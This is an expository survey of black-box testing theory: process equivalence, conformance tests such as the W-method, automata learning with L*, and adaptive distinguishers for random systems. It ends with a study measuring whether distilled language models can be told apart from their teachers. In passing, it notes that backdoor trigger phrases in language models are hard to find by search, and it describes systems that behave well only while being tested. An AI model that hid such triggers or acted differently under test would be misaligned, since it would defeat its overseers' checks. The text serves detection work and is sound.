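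They also allow processes to make choices that have no assigned probabilities. In one of their examples, a process makes such a choice between two branches. The first produces ab with probability 1/3 and ac with probability 2/3. The second produces ab with probability 1/4 and ad with probability 3/4. The proportion of sessions that produce ab need not converge, because the process can favour either branch for any length of time. But however the process chooses, the number of ab sessions will be close to half the number of ac sessions plus a third of the number of ad sessions. If 1,200 sessions split evenly between the branches, the expected numbers are 350 for ab, 400 for ac and 450 for ad, and 400/2 + 450/3 = 350. A tester can check this relation without knowing how the process chooses.

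Theorists call each way of settling the unspecified choices an adversary. Once an adversary is fixed, every sequence of actions has a definite probability, and these probabilities make up a trace distribution. Two processes are trace distribution equivalent, a notion proposed by Roberto Segala, if they have the same set of trace distributions. *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Processes* (Cheung, Stoelinga and Vaandrager, 2007) proves that two processes are equivalent in this sense if and only if no finite test by a tester with a reset can separate them. In these tests, a record of many sessions is accepted as an observation of a process if a hypothesis test would not reject that process as its source. For 100 tosses of a fair coin at the 5% level, the accepted records are those with 40 to 60 heads.

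The result covers all processes in which each action leads to only finitely many possible next steps, and it does not need the minimal probability assumption. The proof uses a principle that Stoelinga and Vaandrager established for such processes, which says that two processes are equivalent if they are equivalent up to every finite depth. The principle can fail when a process has infinitely many options. For example, a process that picks any whole number n and then performs the action *a* n times has the same finite traces as one that can also perform *a* forever.

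U and V have the same trace distributions, so a tester who can reset but not copy them cannot tell them apart. Resetting V and pressing a again tosses its hidden coin again, so replaying the transcript does not produce a second copy of the earlier state. The two sessions are independent, and the probability that both reach c is 1/4, as on U.

Replaying a transcript copies the system's state only if the transcript is the whole state, as it is for a conversational model that stores nothing else. The tester must then get the same replies as before, either by retrying until they recur or by supplying the old transcript directly, if the interface allows it. For such a model, trace equivalence and bisimulation coincide, so copying can't reveal a difference that ordinary sessions would always miss, but it can save many sessions when the transcript of interest is rare. The tester may not be able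 to tell from a deployed service's transcripts whether it also keeps hidden state.

### What the theorem leaves open

Larsen and Skou's theorem supports the first premise of the argument for interactive testing if the tester can copy the process and two processes count as the same when they are bisimilar. Cheung and colleagues' result supports it if the tester can only reset the process and two processes count as the same when they have the same trace distributions. Both results show that some finite test can distinguish each pair of different processes, but neither gives a limit on test length or repetitions that is enough for every pair.

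No fixed test length is enough to distinguish every pair of processes that are not bisimilar. For example, one process may perform the action *a* forever, while another performs it *n* times and then refuses it. Every test that presses *a* at most *n* times in a row has the same result on both, with or without copying, and *n* can be as large as any length the tester chooses.

There is also no general limit on how many repetitions a test may need. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 1/2 and another with probability 1/2 + η. The coupling bound in the previous section limits the gap for any test using N tosses to Nη. If η is one in a billion, a million tosses give a gap of at most 0.001, which is far too small for a reliable verdict.

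A tester can set a limit on the amount of testing in advance by assuming more about the black box. Suppose the tester knows its actions, its maximum number of states, and a value of ε for which the minimal probability assumption holds. Then only finitely many processes are possible, and the amount of testing needed to separate the hardest of them from the reference is enough for all the others. The tester cannot establish these facts from transcripts alone.

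Even without a limit on the number of states, a tester who can copy and knows ε and the full description of the reference can work through a list of all the formulas. The first test uses an error level of α/2, and each later test uses half the level of the one before, so the probability of any false alarm is at most α. If the black box isn't bisimilar to the reference, the tester eventually reaches a formula that separates them and detects the difference there with probability at least 1 − α/2. But the tester doesn't know how far down the list that formula is, so passing any number of tests does not confirm a match.

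### Probabilistic conformance testing

*Model-based testing of probabilistic systems* (Gerhold and Stoelinga, 2017) develops a procedure that engineers can use to get from a specification to a verdict. It uses a relation called probabilistic input/output conformance, or pioco, which extends an established standard for testing systems without probabilities. Pioco compares trace distributions, so the tester doesn't need to copy the system. It is also looser than equivalence because the specification can leave some choices to the implementer.

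The algorithms generate test cases from the specification and run them on the system. A functional check then looks for outputs that the specification forbids, and a statistical check compares the frequencies of the observed traces with the specified probabilities. Silence also counts as an output, so a cash machine that dispenses nothing is faulty if it has accepted a card and valid credentials, but not if no one has inserted a card yet.

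In one of their examples, a music player with two songs should choose each with probability 1/2 every time. A faulty player chooses the first song only 40% of the time. The gap is 0.1, so by the repeat-count formula 922 independent choices are enough to detect it with errors below 1%. Another faulty player never plays the same song twice in a row. Each song still gets half the plays, so counting plays would not reveal the fault, but checking consecutive pairs of songs would. In a fresh session, a correct player has a 1/2 chance of following its opening song with the same song, so the chance that it never does so in seven fresh sessions is 1/128.

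Gerhold and Stoelinga prove that their method is sound and complete. Soundness means that a correct implementation passes, up to the chosen statistical error. Completeness means that the method can detect any deviation from the specification given a large enough sample, though they describe this property as inherently theoretical. They tried the method on a program that simulates a die with coin tosses and on two communication protocols that use random choices to resolve conflicts between devices.

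## Query counts for deterministic finite machines

A deterministic machine always gives the same replies to the same probes after a reset. If a test separates it from a deterministic reference, the gap A is 1 and one session is enough, whereas a random system can pass a test in one session and fail it in the next, so the tester has to repeat each test many times. For deterministic machines, premise 4 therefore takes almost no effort to satisfy, and the effort shifts to premise 2, which requires the tester to find the revealing test within the budget.

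The theory of these machines goes back to Edward Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. In its thought experiments, someone sends inputs to a sealed machine, records the outputs, and tries to infer how the machine works inside. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, credit Moore with the subject's basic framework. Moore also posed the problem of checking a sealed machine against a known design, proposed a method, and asked for a better one.

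A deterministic finite-state machine has a finite number of states, and its current state and the probe together determine the reply and the next state. Soucha (2019), in *Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines*, uses a turnstile as an example. It starts locked, and the two possible probes are inserting a coin and pushing the bar. A coin produces no reply but unlocks the bar, and more coins have no effect while it is unlocked. If the bar is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again.

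### Why the number of states needs a limit

For any finite experiment, there is a machine that matches the reference for as long as the experiment lasts and then deviates. Suppose a tester plans to check a turnstile with sessions of up to 1,000 probes. A faulty turnstile could count the probes since its last reset, respond correctly to the first 1,000, and then jam. It needs 2,000 states to track the count and the position of the bar. No session in the plan is long enough to reveal the jam, so the turnstile passes. Longer sessions don't solve the problem, because a machine with more states can count higher.

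If the tester knows that the black box has at most n states, only finitely many machines are possible, and a finite experiment can rule out all the wrong ones. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) lists this limit among the assumptions that testers usually make. The others are that the black box behaves like some finite-state machine, accepts the same probes as the reference, and does not change during the test. The paper also describes a "demonic" system that behaves well during some experiments and changes afterwards, which no test could catch.

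A device's memory size limits how many states it can have, but this limit is rarely useful, since even ten bits allow 1,024 states. Lee and Yannakakis report that the literature usually assumes instead that faults add no states, so the only possible faults are wrong replies and steps to the wrong next state. This assumption is reasonable for a product built from the reference's design, but harder to justify if the tester suspects that somebody has swapped the whole machine.

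### The combination lock

Even with a limit on the number of states, a test may need an enormous number of queries. Yannakakis, in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, illustrates this with a combination lock and credits the result to Moore. The lock has n states in a row and accepts p different digits. In each state before the last, one digit moves the lock to the next state and any other digit sends it back to the start. The output is "open" in the last state and "closed" in all the others.

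The combination has n − 1 digits, so there are pⁿ⁻¹ possibilities. The lock cannot open until the last n − 1 digits entered are the combination, and each new digit completes only one string of that length. To be certain of opening it, a tester must therefore enter at least pⁿ⁻¹ digits. For p = 10, that is at least 10,000 digits for a lock with five states and a billion for one with ten. Choosing each digit based on earlier replies doesn't help, because every reply before the lock opens is "closed".

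The same difficulty arises in checking a match. Suppose the reference is a lock that never opens, which needs only one state. A tester who knows only that the black box has at most n states must still try every combination before declaring a match. Yannakakis describes a black box that copies the reference except for one step that leads into a combination lock. If the lock adds k states, the test grows longer by a factor of pᵏ. Hidden trigger phrases in language models create a similar search problem, with far more possible probes.

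### The Vasilevskii-Chow method

The best-known method for checking a black box against a fully described reference is the W-method, which comes from M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and T. S. Chow (1978). It requires a reliable reset. Replaying the same inputs after a reset brings a deterministic machine back to the same state, so a tester can reset and replay instead of copying the machine.

Lee and Yannakakis demonstrate the method on a machine with three states and two probes, a and b:

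| State | Reply to a | Next state | Reply to b | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0 | s₁ | 1 | s₂ |
| s₂ | 1 | s₂ | 1 | s₃ |
| s₃ | 0 | s₃ | 0 | s₁ |

We assume for now that the black box also has at most three states. The tester first finds probes that identify each state of the reference. Only s₂ replies 1 to a, so a alone identifies it. Both s₁ and s₃ reply 0 to a but differ in their replies to b, so the tester needs both probes to identify either. Sending a could change the state of a faulty black box, so the tester resets it and returns it to the same state before sending b.

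The test then has three parts:

1. **Reach every state.** After a reset the machine should be in s₁. Sending b should take it to s₂, and sending b twice should take it to s₃. The tester confirms each state with its identifying probes. If the replies are correct, the black box has three states that behave differently from one another, and it has no room for any more.
2. **Exercise every transition.** For each state and each probe, the tester resets the machine, returns to that state, sends the probe and checks the reply.
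3. **Identify the state reached.** After each transition, the tester sends the identifying probes for the state where the reference would now be, with a fresh session for each.

Many of these sessions are the opening parts of others. Leaving those out gives seven sessions with 23 probes in total:

| Probes after reset | Correct replies | Transition checked at the end |
|---|---|---|
| a a | 0 0 | a from s₁ to s₁ |
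| a b | 0 1 | a from s₁ to s₁ |
| b a a | 1 1 1 | a from s₂ to s₂ |
| b b a a | 1 1 0 0 | a from s₃ to s₃ |
| b b a b | 1 1 0 0 | a from s₃ to s₃ |
| b b b a | 1 1 0 0 | b from s₃ to s₁ |
| b b b b | 1 1 0 1 | b from s₃ to s₁ |

A tester might send only a b a b a b, which uses every transition once. The correct replies are 0 1 1 1 0 0. If a faulty machine gives the right reply to b in s₃ but moves to s₂ instead of s₁, all the replies are still correct because the session ends with that transition. The session b b b a exposes the fault because its last reply is 1 instead of 0.

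A black box that passes all seven sessions certainly matches the reference if it has at most three states and the other assumptions hold. The test has no false-alarm rate to set because nothing in it depends on chance.

### The cost of extra states

Suppose the reference has l states and the black box has at most n, where n may be larger than l. The black box may then have up to n − l states that the tester has not yet visited. From each known state, the tester tries every sequence of up to n − l + 1 probes instead of single probes. These sequences are long enough to pass through all the extra states and take a transition out of the last one. After each sequence, the tester again identifies the state reached.

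Multiplying a few numbers gives the total. There are l known states to start from, and about pⁿ⁻ˡ⁺¹ sequences to try from each. Lee and Yannakakis note that l − 1 identifying sequences, each of at most l − 1 probes, are always enough for a reference with no redundant states. Each session therefore has fewer than 2n probes. The product is of order

l² · n · pⁿ⁻ˡ⁺¹,

which is the bound that Gaudel and colleagues give. For a reference with five states and ten possible probes, it grows as follows:

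| Most states the black box may have | Value of l² · n · pⁿ⁻ˡ⁺¹ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,250 |
| 6 | 15,000 |
| 7 | 175,000 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 |
| 10 | 250,000,000 |

These values omit a constant factor, so they show how the number of probes grows, not the exact number. If the black box has no extra states, the expression becomes p · l³. Vasilevskii proved that some machines need a test of that order, so no method can do much better in the worst case. The combination lock shows that exponential growth with the number of extra states is also unavoidable.

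Soucha states that if a black box passes such a test but still differs from the reference, it has more than k extra states, where k is the number the tester allowed for. If the tester allows for no extra states, the W-method requires three sessions for the turnstile: push, push; coin, push, push; and coin, coin, push. The last of these catches a turnstile that locks again on every second coin. But a turnstile with a third state, which lets two people through after two coins, passes all three sessions. The session coin, coin, push, push would expose it, and the W-method includes that session once the tester allows for one extra state.

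Newer methods, several of them developed in Soucha's thesis, give the same guarantee with fewer probes. Yannakakis reports that when the black box has no extra states, a test whose length grows only slightly faster than p · n is enough for almost all reference machines, so machines that need p · n³ probes are unusual.

The number of states is a bigger obstacle for real software. Each yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states, so 20 such variables allow more than a million, and the cube of that is more than 10¹⁸. Lee and Yannakakis say that complete tests are too long to be practical even for medium-sized machines. Engineers often settle for tests that use each transition at least once, although these can miss a transition that leads to the wrong state, as the session a b a b a b did.

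### Adaptive and preset tests

Checking a black box against a reference is one of three tasks that Yannakakis distinguishes. They differ in what the tester already knows:

| Task | What the tester knows | Probes needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Find the current state | The machine's full description | Order n² if the test is adaptive, exponential if it is preset |
| Check conformance | The reference, and that the black box has no more states than it | Order p · n³ with a reliable reset |
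| Identify an unknown machine | Only a limit on its number of states | At least pⁿ⁻¹ |

The tester fixes all the probes in advance in a preset test, but can choose each probe based on the replies so far in an adaptive test. For the three-state machine, the preset sequence a b identifies the starting state, because the replies are 0 1 from s₁, 1 1 from s₂ and 0 0 from s₃. An adaptive tester would also start with a, but could stop if the reply is 1, because only s₂ gives that reply.

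Adaptivity saves at most one probe here but can save far more on other machines. Lee and Yannakakis report that whenever an adaptive test can identify the starting state, one with length of order n² exists, and an efficient algorithm can find it. The shortest preset test may be exponentially long. Deciding whether a preset test exists is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

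The difference can arise, for example, when the black box is one of six dials, with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions. Each dial stores a 0 or a 1. The probe "step" turns the dial by one position and shows which dial it is. The probe "read" shows the stored digit if the dial is at the top, and otherwise sets the digit to 0. Every dial starts one step past the top.

An adaptive tester steps once, sees which dial it is, steps on to the top and reads the digit. This takes at most 13 probes. A preset tester doesn't know which dial will be there, so the first read must come when all six would be at the top together. That first happens after 30,029 steps, one fewer than the product of the six numbers, so the test takes 30,030 probes.

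Some machines allow neither kind of test, even when no two of their states are equivalent. This happens if every first probe sends some pair of states to the same next state with the same reply, since the tester can then never find out which of the two states the machine started in. In conformance checking, a reset solves this by letting the tester return the machine to the same state and try another probe.

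A tester who cannot reset the black box can use the limit on its number of states. Lee and Yannakakis illustrate a method that F. C. Hennie published in 1964. In the three-state example, the tester wants to know how one state of the black box replies to both a and b, but sending a may change the state. The tester sends a three times and receives 0 each time. Counting the starting state, the black box has now been in four states, at most three of them different, so its current state must be one it was in before and would reply 0 to a. The tester can send b instead, and a reply of 1 shows that a single state gives both replies expected from s₁.

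Hennie's tests can become exponentially long when states need many identifying sequences. Lee and Yannakakis avoid this by choosing the checks at random. Their algorithm produces a test of order p · n³ + p′ · n⁴ · log n probes, where p′ is the smaller of p and n. With high probability, the test catches every faulty machine with at most n states. Doubling its length squares the probability of missing one, so a 1% risk becomes 0.01%. This risk comes only from the tester's random choices.

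### Learning a machine without a description

If the tester has no description of the black box, an algorithm can try to build one. The best-known such algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 and which uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, L* resets the black box, sends a sequence of probes and records the replies. In a conjecture query, it proposes a complete model to a "teacher", which either confirms the model or supplies a counterexample, a sequence on which the model and the black box disagree.

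L* keeps a list of input sequences that reach states and a list of sequences that test them. It treats two states as the same until a test produces different outputs from them, which proves they are different. Once every input from every known state leads to a known state, L* has a complete model to propose.

When L* is applied to the turnstile that admits two people after two coins, it first finds one state where a push fails and another where it succeeds. A second coin seems to change nothing, because a push still succeeds, so the algorithm proposes the ordinary two-state turnstile. The teacher replies with the counterexample coin, coin, push, push, which leads the algorithm to distinguish the state after one coin from the state after two.

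Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so L* makes at most n conjecture queries. Gaudel and colleagues give its total complexity as order m · n², where m is the length of the longest counterexample. L* avoids the exponential search that the combination lock otherwise requires because the teacher supplies the counterexamples. If L* proposes a lock that never opens, the teacher's counterexample contains the combination.

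A tester with a black box has no such teacher. Soucha notes that in practice a testing method usually takes the teacher's place, so the final model has the same kind of guarantee as a conformance test. Black-box checking, which looks for violations of a stated requirement, also combines learning and testing. It learns a model, searches the model for a violation, and tries the violating sequence on the real system. If the system behaves differently from the model, the sequence is a counterexample used to improve the model. If the model contains no violation, the tester looks for other differences between the model and the system. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023) say in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* that testers typically do this with random sequences.

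Random sampling can also replace the teacher with a precise guarantee. The tester chooses a probability distribution over sessions, draws sessions from it, and compares the black box's replies with the proposed model's. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample. If there is none after enough samples, the tester accepts the model. According to Gaudel and colleagues, the number of samples needed to replace all the conjecture queries is at most of order

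(n + 1/ε) · (n ln(1/δ) + n²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted model then disagrees with the black box on less than a fraction ε of sessions from the chosen distribution. For n = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, the expression is about 16,000. It doesn't include the number of possible probes.

This conclusion is weaker than an exact match. The samples may be unrepresentative, with probability at most δ, and even if they are representative, the model may still be wrong on some sessions. Computer scientists call such a model "probably approximately correct", a term from Leslie Valiant's theory of learning. Similarly, a tester comparing a black box with a known reference can conclude that the two are probably approximately equal.

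Sampling avoids the exponential number of queries because it allows rare differences between the system and the model. A random nine-digit entry opens a ten-state lock with probability one in a billion, so a tester who samples entries at random would almost certainly accept a model that never opens. But the guarantee holds only for the distribution the tester chose, and the same model is wrong every time for someone who knows the combination and always enters it.

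## What multi-turn, adaptive questioning adds

On the six dials, an adaptive tester needed 13 probes, while a preset one needed 30,030. Adaptivity can matter even more with stochastic systems, because their replies may contain information that nobody could have predicted. Cryptographers have studied adaptive attacks closely, since an attacker can often choose each message after seeing how the cipher encrypted the earlier ones.

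### Random systems and distinguishing advantage

Maurer (2002), in *Indistinguishability of Random Systems*, gave the subject its standard definition. Write X₁, X₂, ... for the probes and Y₁, Y₂, ... for the replies. A random system is the sequence of conditional distributions

P(Yᵢ | X₁, ..., Xᵢ, Y₁, ..., Yᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, 2, 3, ...

The distribution for turn i gives the probability of every possible reply at that turn, given all the probes so far and all the earlier replies. Two devices with the same distributions are the same random system, however they work inside. The relay that secretly tosses a coin between two models is therefore the same random system as its determinised version. This kind of sameness is trace equivalence for stochastic systems.

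The definition fits a conversation well. A chatbot's reply can depend on everything either side has written, and the distributions can change from turn to turn. If the service keeps hidden notes during a session, the conditional probabilities average over what those notes might contain.

Maurer's tester picks each probe using the transcript so far and gives a verdict after q queries. The distinguishing advantage is the largest gap that any such tester can create:

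Δ_q(S, T) = max over testers of |P("different" on S) − P("different" on T)|.

The gap A in the repeat-count formula was for one particular test. Δ_q is the largest A that any tester, even one with unlimited computing power, can achieve in a session of q turns. If the tester is equally likely to get either of the two systems, the best possible chance of identifying it correctly is 1/2 + Δ_q/2.

Extra turns can help even a tester who fixes every probe in advance. Maurer describes a beacon, which gives a fresh random reply every time, and a uniform random function, which gives a random reply to each new probe but the same reply if the probe is repeated. With 100 possible replies, a single probe gives no advantage in distinguishing the two. Sending the same probe twice gives an advantage of 0.99, because the function repeats its reply and the beacon does so only one time in 100. If a reset makes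 the function produce new random replies, sending the probe once in each of two sessions gives no advantage.

### A number that the tester must send back

In other cases the tester has to use earlier replies to choose later queries. Suppose system S answers the first query with a random number r, drawn uniformly from M values, and answers the second query "yes" if that query is r and "no" otherwise. System T also answers the first query with a random number but always answers the second "no". S works like a help desk that issues ticket numbers and later recognises them, while T works like an imitation that issues numbers without recording them.

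An adaptive tester reads r and sends it back. S replies "yes" and T replies "no", so two turns distinguish them with certainty, and Δ₂(S, T) = 1. A tester who must fix both probes in advance has to guess r, and succeeds with probability 1/M. If M is a million, that tester needs about 4.6 million sessions for a 99% chance of seeing at least one "yes".

The combination lock in the previous section revealed nothing before it opened, but here the first reply contains the combination.

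A preset tester can still detect the difference eventually, and the same is true of any difference an adaptive tester can detect. Lanzenberger and Maurer prove in *Coupling of Random Systems* that if two systems give the same distribution of replies to every fixed sequence of probes, no adaptive tester can distinguish them either. Adaptivity therefore does not affect premise 1, that for any difference some finite test exposes it. It affects premises 2 and 4, which concern finding a good test and being able to run enough sessions.

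If an adaptive tester has advantage Δ over q turns, with p possible probes at each turn, then some preset tester has advantage at least Δ/pᵠ⁻¹. The preset tester sends the same first probe, chooses the other q − 1 at random in advance, and declares a difference only if the adaptive tester would have sent those same probes and declared a difference. The random choices match the adaptive tester's probes with probability 1/pᵠ⁻¹, which gives the bound. The ticket example meets it exactly, with Δ = 1, q = 2 and p = M. For a ten-turn conversation with five permitted messages per turn, presetting the probes reduces the best achievable advantage by a factor of at most 5⁹, or 1,953,125.

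### The coupling theorem

Finding Δ_q directly requires searching every adaptive strategy. Lanzenberger and Maurer proved in 2020 that one can instead compare the two systems without referring to a tester.

If all of a system's random choices were made before the session started, the system would be deterministic, and a table could list its reply to every possible sequence of probes. A random system is therefore equivalent to one that picks such a table at random before the session and answers from it.

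Different lotteries can produce the same behaviour. In a small case based on one of Lanzenberger and Maurer's examples, a session has one turn and the probe is 0 or 1. System S replies with a fair coin toss whatever the probe. System T returns the opposite of the probe 60% of the time and the probe itself 40% of the time. Only four tables are possible:

| Table | Reply to 0 | Reply to 1 | S, version 1 | S, version 2 | T |
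|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Same bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Opposite bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Both versions of S answer either probe with a fair coin toss, so a tester with one query cannot tell them apart. Version 1 shares no tables with T, so the total variation distance between their lotteries is 1. Version 2 is at distance 0.1 from T. The best one-query tester's advantage in distinguishing S from T is also 0.1, because the probability of a 1 on either probe differs by 0.1 between them.

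By the theorem, this agreement holds for any two random systems. The best advantage of an adaptive tester equals the smallest total variation distance between lotteries that produce the two behaviours.

One half of the proof is easy. The table and the tester's strategy together determine the transcript, so the transcripts can't differ more than the lotteries do. For the other half, Lanzenberger and Maurer build a closest pair of lotteries one turn at a time. This step relies on an adaptive tester, which can choose the best continuation separately after each reply.

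The theorem also has a coupling interpretation. Two lotteries at distance d can share their random choices so that they draw the same table with probability 1 − d. In the example, both systems draw "same bit" with probability 0.4 and both draw "opposite bit" with probability 0.5. With the remaining probability of 0.1, S draws "same bit" and T draws "opposite bit". An advantage of 0.1 therefore means that the systems can be run side by side so that in 90% of runs they behave identically, whatever questions are asked.

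It does not mean that S behaves like T in 90% of its sessions. When the tables agree, the shared table is "opposite bit" about 56% of the time (0.5/0.9), which matches neither system. Lanzenberger and Maurer warn against this misreading because it leads to false security bounds.

The coupling of tables gives the tester's advantage exactly. The bisimilarity distance also came from a coupling, but it can overstate that advantage, as it did for the two whirring drinks machines.

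In the ticket example, every table for S contains a "yes" after each possible first probe, at the number S has just issued. No table for T contains a "yes", so the distance is 1 for every choice of lotteries. If S instead accepts a hidden number unrelated to the one it issues, one lottery for S puts a single "yes" at a random place in every table, again at distance 1 from T. A second lottery draws a table that accepts every number with probability 1/M, and otherwise a table that accepts none. Both lotteries produce the same behaviour over two turns, but the second is only 1/M from T, so by the theorem even an adaptive tester can do no better than 1/M.

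The theorem covers finite systems that the tester runs once. A tester who could rewind a system and send a different probe while keeping its random choices the same could distinguish the two versions of S in the table.

### Adapting from one session to the next

A tester who can reset the system can adapt questions within a session or between sessions. Adapting between sessions usually helps much less, which follows from results about memoryless systems, whose replies depend only on the current probe. If resets work, those results apply to whole sessions, with the tester's plan for the session as the probe and the finished transcript as the reply.

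Harrow, Hassidim and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive versus non-adaptive strategies for quantum channel discrimination*, point out that adaptivity can still help a little in this setting. The following probabilities of a "yes" give an example:

| Probe | Reference | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 0 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If both queries are fixed in advance, the best choice is to send b twice, which gives an advantage of 0.72. An adaptive tester also starts with b and sends it again after a "yes". After a "no", which is evidence for the substitute, the tester switches to a, because a "yes" to a would prove that the system is the reference. This raises the advantage to 0.75.

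The benefit of adaptive questioning fades over many queries. Hayashi (2008), in *Discrimination of two channels by adaptive methods and its application to quantum system*, proves that when both systems are memoryless and known to the tester, adaptivity does not improve the exponential rate at which the error probability falls. Sending the most informative probe every time achieves the best rate. For repeated sessions, this means finding the best session plan, which may itself be adaptive, and repeating it.

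The assumption that both systems are known is a serious restriction, because a relay customer seldom knows which substitute to expect. Hayashi contrasts his result with estimating an unknown quantity, where adaptive methods do improve accuracy because the best measurement depends on the quantity's value. A customer could similarly use early sessions to learn which kind of substitute to look for.

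More sessions cannot turn high confidence into certainty. Harrow and colleagues note that if one use cannot perfectly distinguish two classical memoryless systems, no finite number of uses can. Whatever the tester sends, there is some reply that both systems could give, and the tester could receive such a reply every time. This limit does not apply to the ticket example, because S stores r from the first turn to the second. Nor does it always apply to quantum systems, even those without memory. Harrow and colleagues describe two quantum devices whose first output is a "key" for the second input, so two adaptive uses distinguish them perfectly, while no number of preset uses can.

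### When adaptivity gives no benefit

Adaptivity is also unnecessary for telling apart two known deterministic systems, because the tester can calculate both systems' replies beforehand and send the probes that lead to the first disagreement.

For stochastic systems, Maurer gives a condition based on a telltale event, before which the two systems behave identically. Imagine two registries that assign each name a random number from 1 to a million and always give the same name the same number, but only the first can give two names the same number. The registries behave identically until two names share a number, so the tester's advantage in telling them apart is at most the chance of making that happen. For q different names and n numbers, that chance is below q²/(2n), or 0.5% for 100 names.

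Choosing the names adaptively doesn't raise this chance. If no numbers have coincided after 40 names, the next name produces a coincidence with probability 40 in a million, whatever the 40 numbers were. Maurer's theorem covers cases like this, where the probability of the event at the next turn, given that it has not yet happened, may depend on the probes but not on the earlier replies. In these cases, the best adaptive tester is no more likely to trigger the event than the best preset one.

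In *Understanding Adaptivity*, Jetchev, Özen and Stam found that later uses of the theorem had dropped this hypothesis. Maurer had stated the theorem correctly but without a proof. The only published proof they knew of, by Krzysztof Pietrzak, was for a version without the hypothesis. That version required only that, until the event happens, the system's replies follow the distributions of some random system.

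Their counterexample is a random shuffle. Four numbered balls are placed at random in four numbered boxes, one in each, and the tester opens two boxes in search of a ball that matches its box. A tester who chooses boxes 1 and 2 in advance succeeds with probability 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/12 = 5/12. An adaptive tester might open box 1 and find ball 3. Box 3 then can't contain its own ball, so the tester opens box 2 or 4, where the chance of a match is 1/3. This strategy succeeds with probability 1/4 + (3/4)(1/3) = 1/2. The shuffle satisfies Pietrzak's requirement, but the chance of a match at the second box depends on the first reply.

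Jetchev and colleagues proved a corrected theorem that includes both requirements. They also checked the published results that relied on the faulty version and found no security claims that failed, because those systems satisfied the missing hypothesis.

Adaptivity also stops helping when the replies hide everything the tester could use. In *Indistinguishability Amplification*, Maurer, Pietrzak and Renner (2007) consider two independent random functions whose replies are added together, wrapping round like hours on a clock. If either function were perfectly random, it would mask the other completely. They prove that an adaptive tester's advantage in telling the sum from a perfectly random function is at most the sum of the preset testers' advantages against the two functions. If preset testers have an advantage of at most 0.01 against each function, adaptive testers have at most 0.02 against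 the sum.

### Testers with limited queries and computing power

These theorems apply to testers with unlimited computing power, and Maurer and colleagues note that some of their results are false for testers with limited computing power under standard cryptographic assumptions. The difference matters in practice because no real tester can try every key of a good cipher, which is how someone with unlimited time could distinguish it from true randomness.

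Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, brings such limits to language models. Distillation trains a small "student" model on the replies of a larger "teacher", and Hasan asks whether a tester can still tell the two apart. The definition uses a game:

1. A challenger secretly chooses the teacher or the student with equal probability.
2. The tester sends at most q prompts and uses at most t units of computation. The prompts relate to a stated distribution, and the tester may choose them in advance or adaptively.
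3. The challenger returns the chosen model's replies.
4. The tester guesses which model it was.

The tester's advantage is the distance between the probability of a correct guess and 1/2, so Hasan's figures are half of Maurer's Δ. The student is (ε, q, t, 𝔸)-indistinguishable from the teacher if no tester in the class 𝔸 has an advantage above ε.

Hasan tested two pairs of small open models. Each pair had a teacher with 3 billion parameters, and the students had 0.5 billion (Qwen) and 1 billion (Llama). The 5,000 artificial prompts covered ten categories, such as coding, summarisation and conflicting instructions. The students trained on the teachers' replies to 4,000 prompts, and Hasan used the other 1,000 for evaluation. Training brought the students' replies closer in meaning to the teachers'. Average similarity (maximum 1) rose from 0.788 to 0.862 for the Qwen pair and from 0.814 to 0.874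 for the Llama pair.

The testers were classifiers built on the language models DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Each classifier took one prompt and one reply and predicted which model had written the reply. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Student | Classifier | Accuracy before distillation | Accuracy after | Δ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | DistilBERT | 0.778 | 0.598 | 0.196 |
| Qwen | RoBERTa | 0.584 | 0.553 | 0.106 |
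| Llama | DistilBERT | 0.649 | 0.545 | 0.090 |
| Llama | RoBERTa | 0.657 | 0.499 | 0.002 |

The accuracies are averages over three training runs, and RoBERTa's results on Qwen varied widely between runs. Distillation made the students harder to detect in every row.

The two Llama rows show why the verdict depends on the class of testers. After distillation, RoBERTa found no sign of a difference, while DistilBERT still found one in the same pair of models. The definition concerns the best tester in the class, but an experiment can try only a few, so each measured advantage estimates a lower limit on the best one. A large advantage can refute a claim of indistinguishability, but when the measured advantage is small, an untried tester could still tell the models apart.

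Hasan also had a Llama model compare the Qwen teacher's and student's replies to the same prompt and pick out the teacher's. Hasan counted only answers that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places. The judge's accuracy fell from 0.658 to 0.581 after distillation, for advantages of 0.158 and 0.081 on Hasan's scale. But the judge was consistent on only 64% of prompts before distillation and 53% after. If it could only guess on the rest, its advantages over all prompts would be about 0.10 and 0.04. The remaining differences were clearest on prompts about style and format, prompts with typos or rewording, and technical and coding questions. A tester who learned this could concentrate on those prompts.

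The limit on queries matters just as much. The classifiers judged one reply at a time, so their figures are for q = 1. Even if DistilBERT's Δ of 0.196 on the distilled Qwen student were the best possible from a single reply, about 240 independent prompts would identify the model with error probabilities below 1%, according to the repeat-count formula.

Hasan's definition permits adaptive testers, but the experiments used fixed prompts, and Hasan leaves adaptive testing to future work. The classifiers most resemble a class of testers that Maurer and colleagues define, which receive replies to random probes and cannot choose the probes. Such testers would almost never tell the two ticket systems apart, though an adaptive tester can do so in two turns. The earlier bound of nε over n turns does not extend the single-reply results to conversations, because it requires the two models to be close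 after every shared history, and the experiments compared only their opening replies.

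## How many samples a stochastic difference costs

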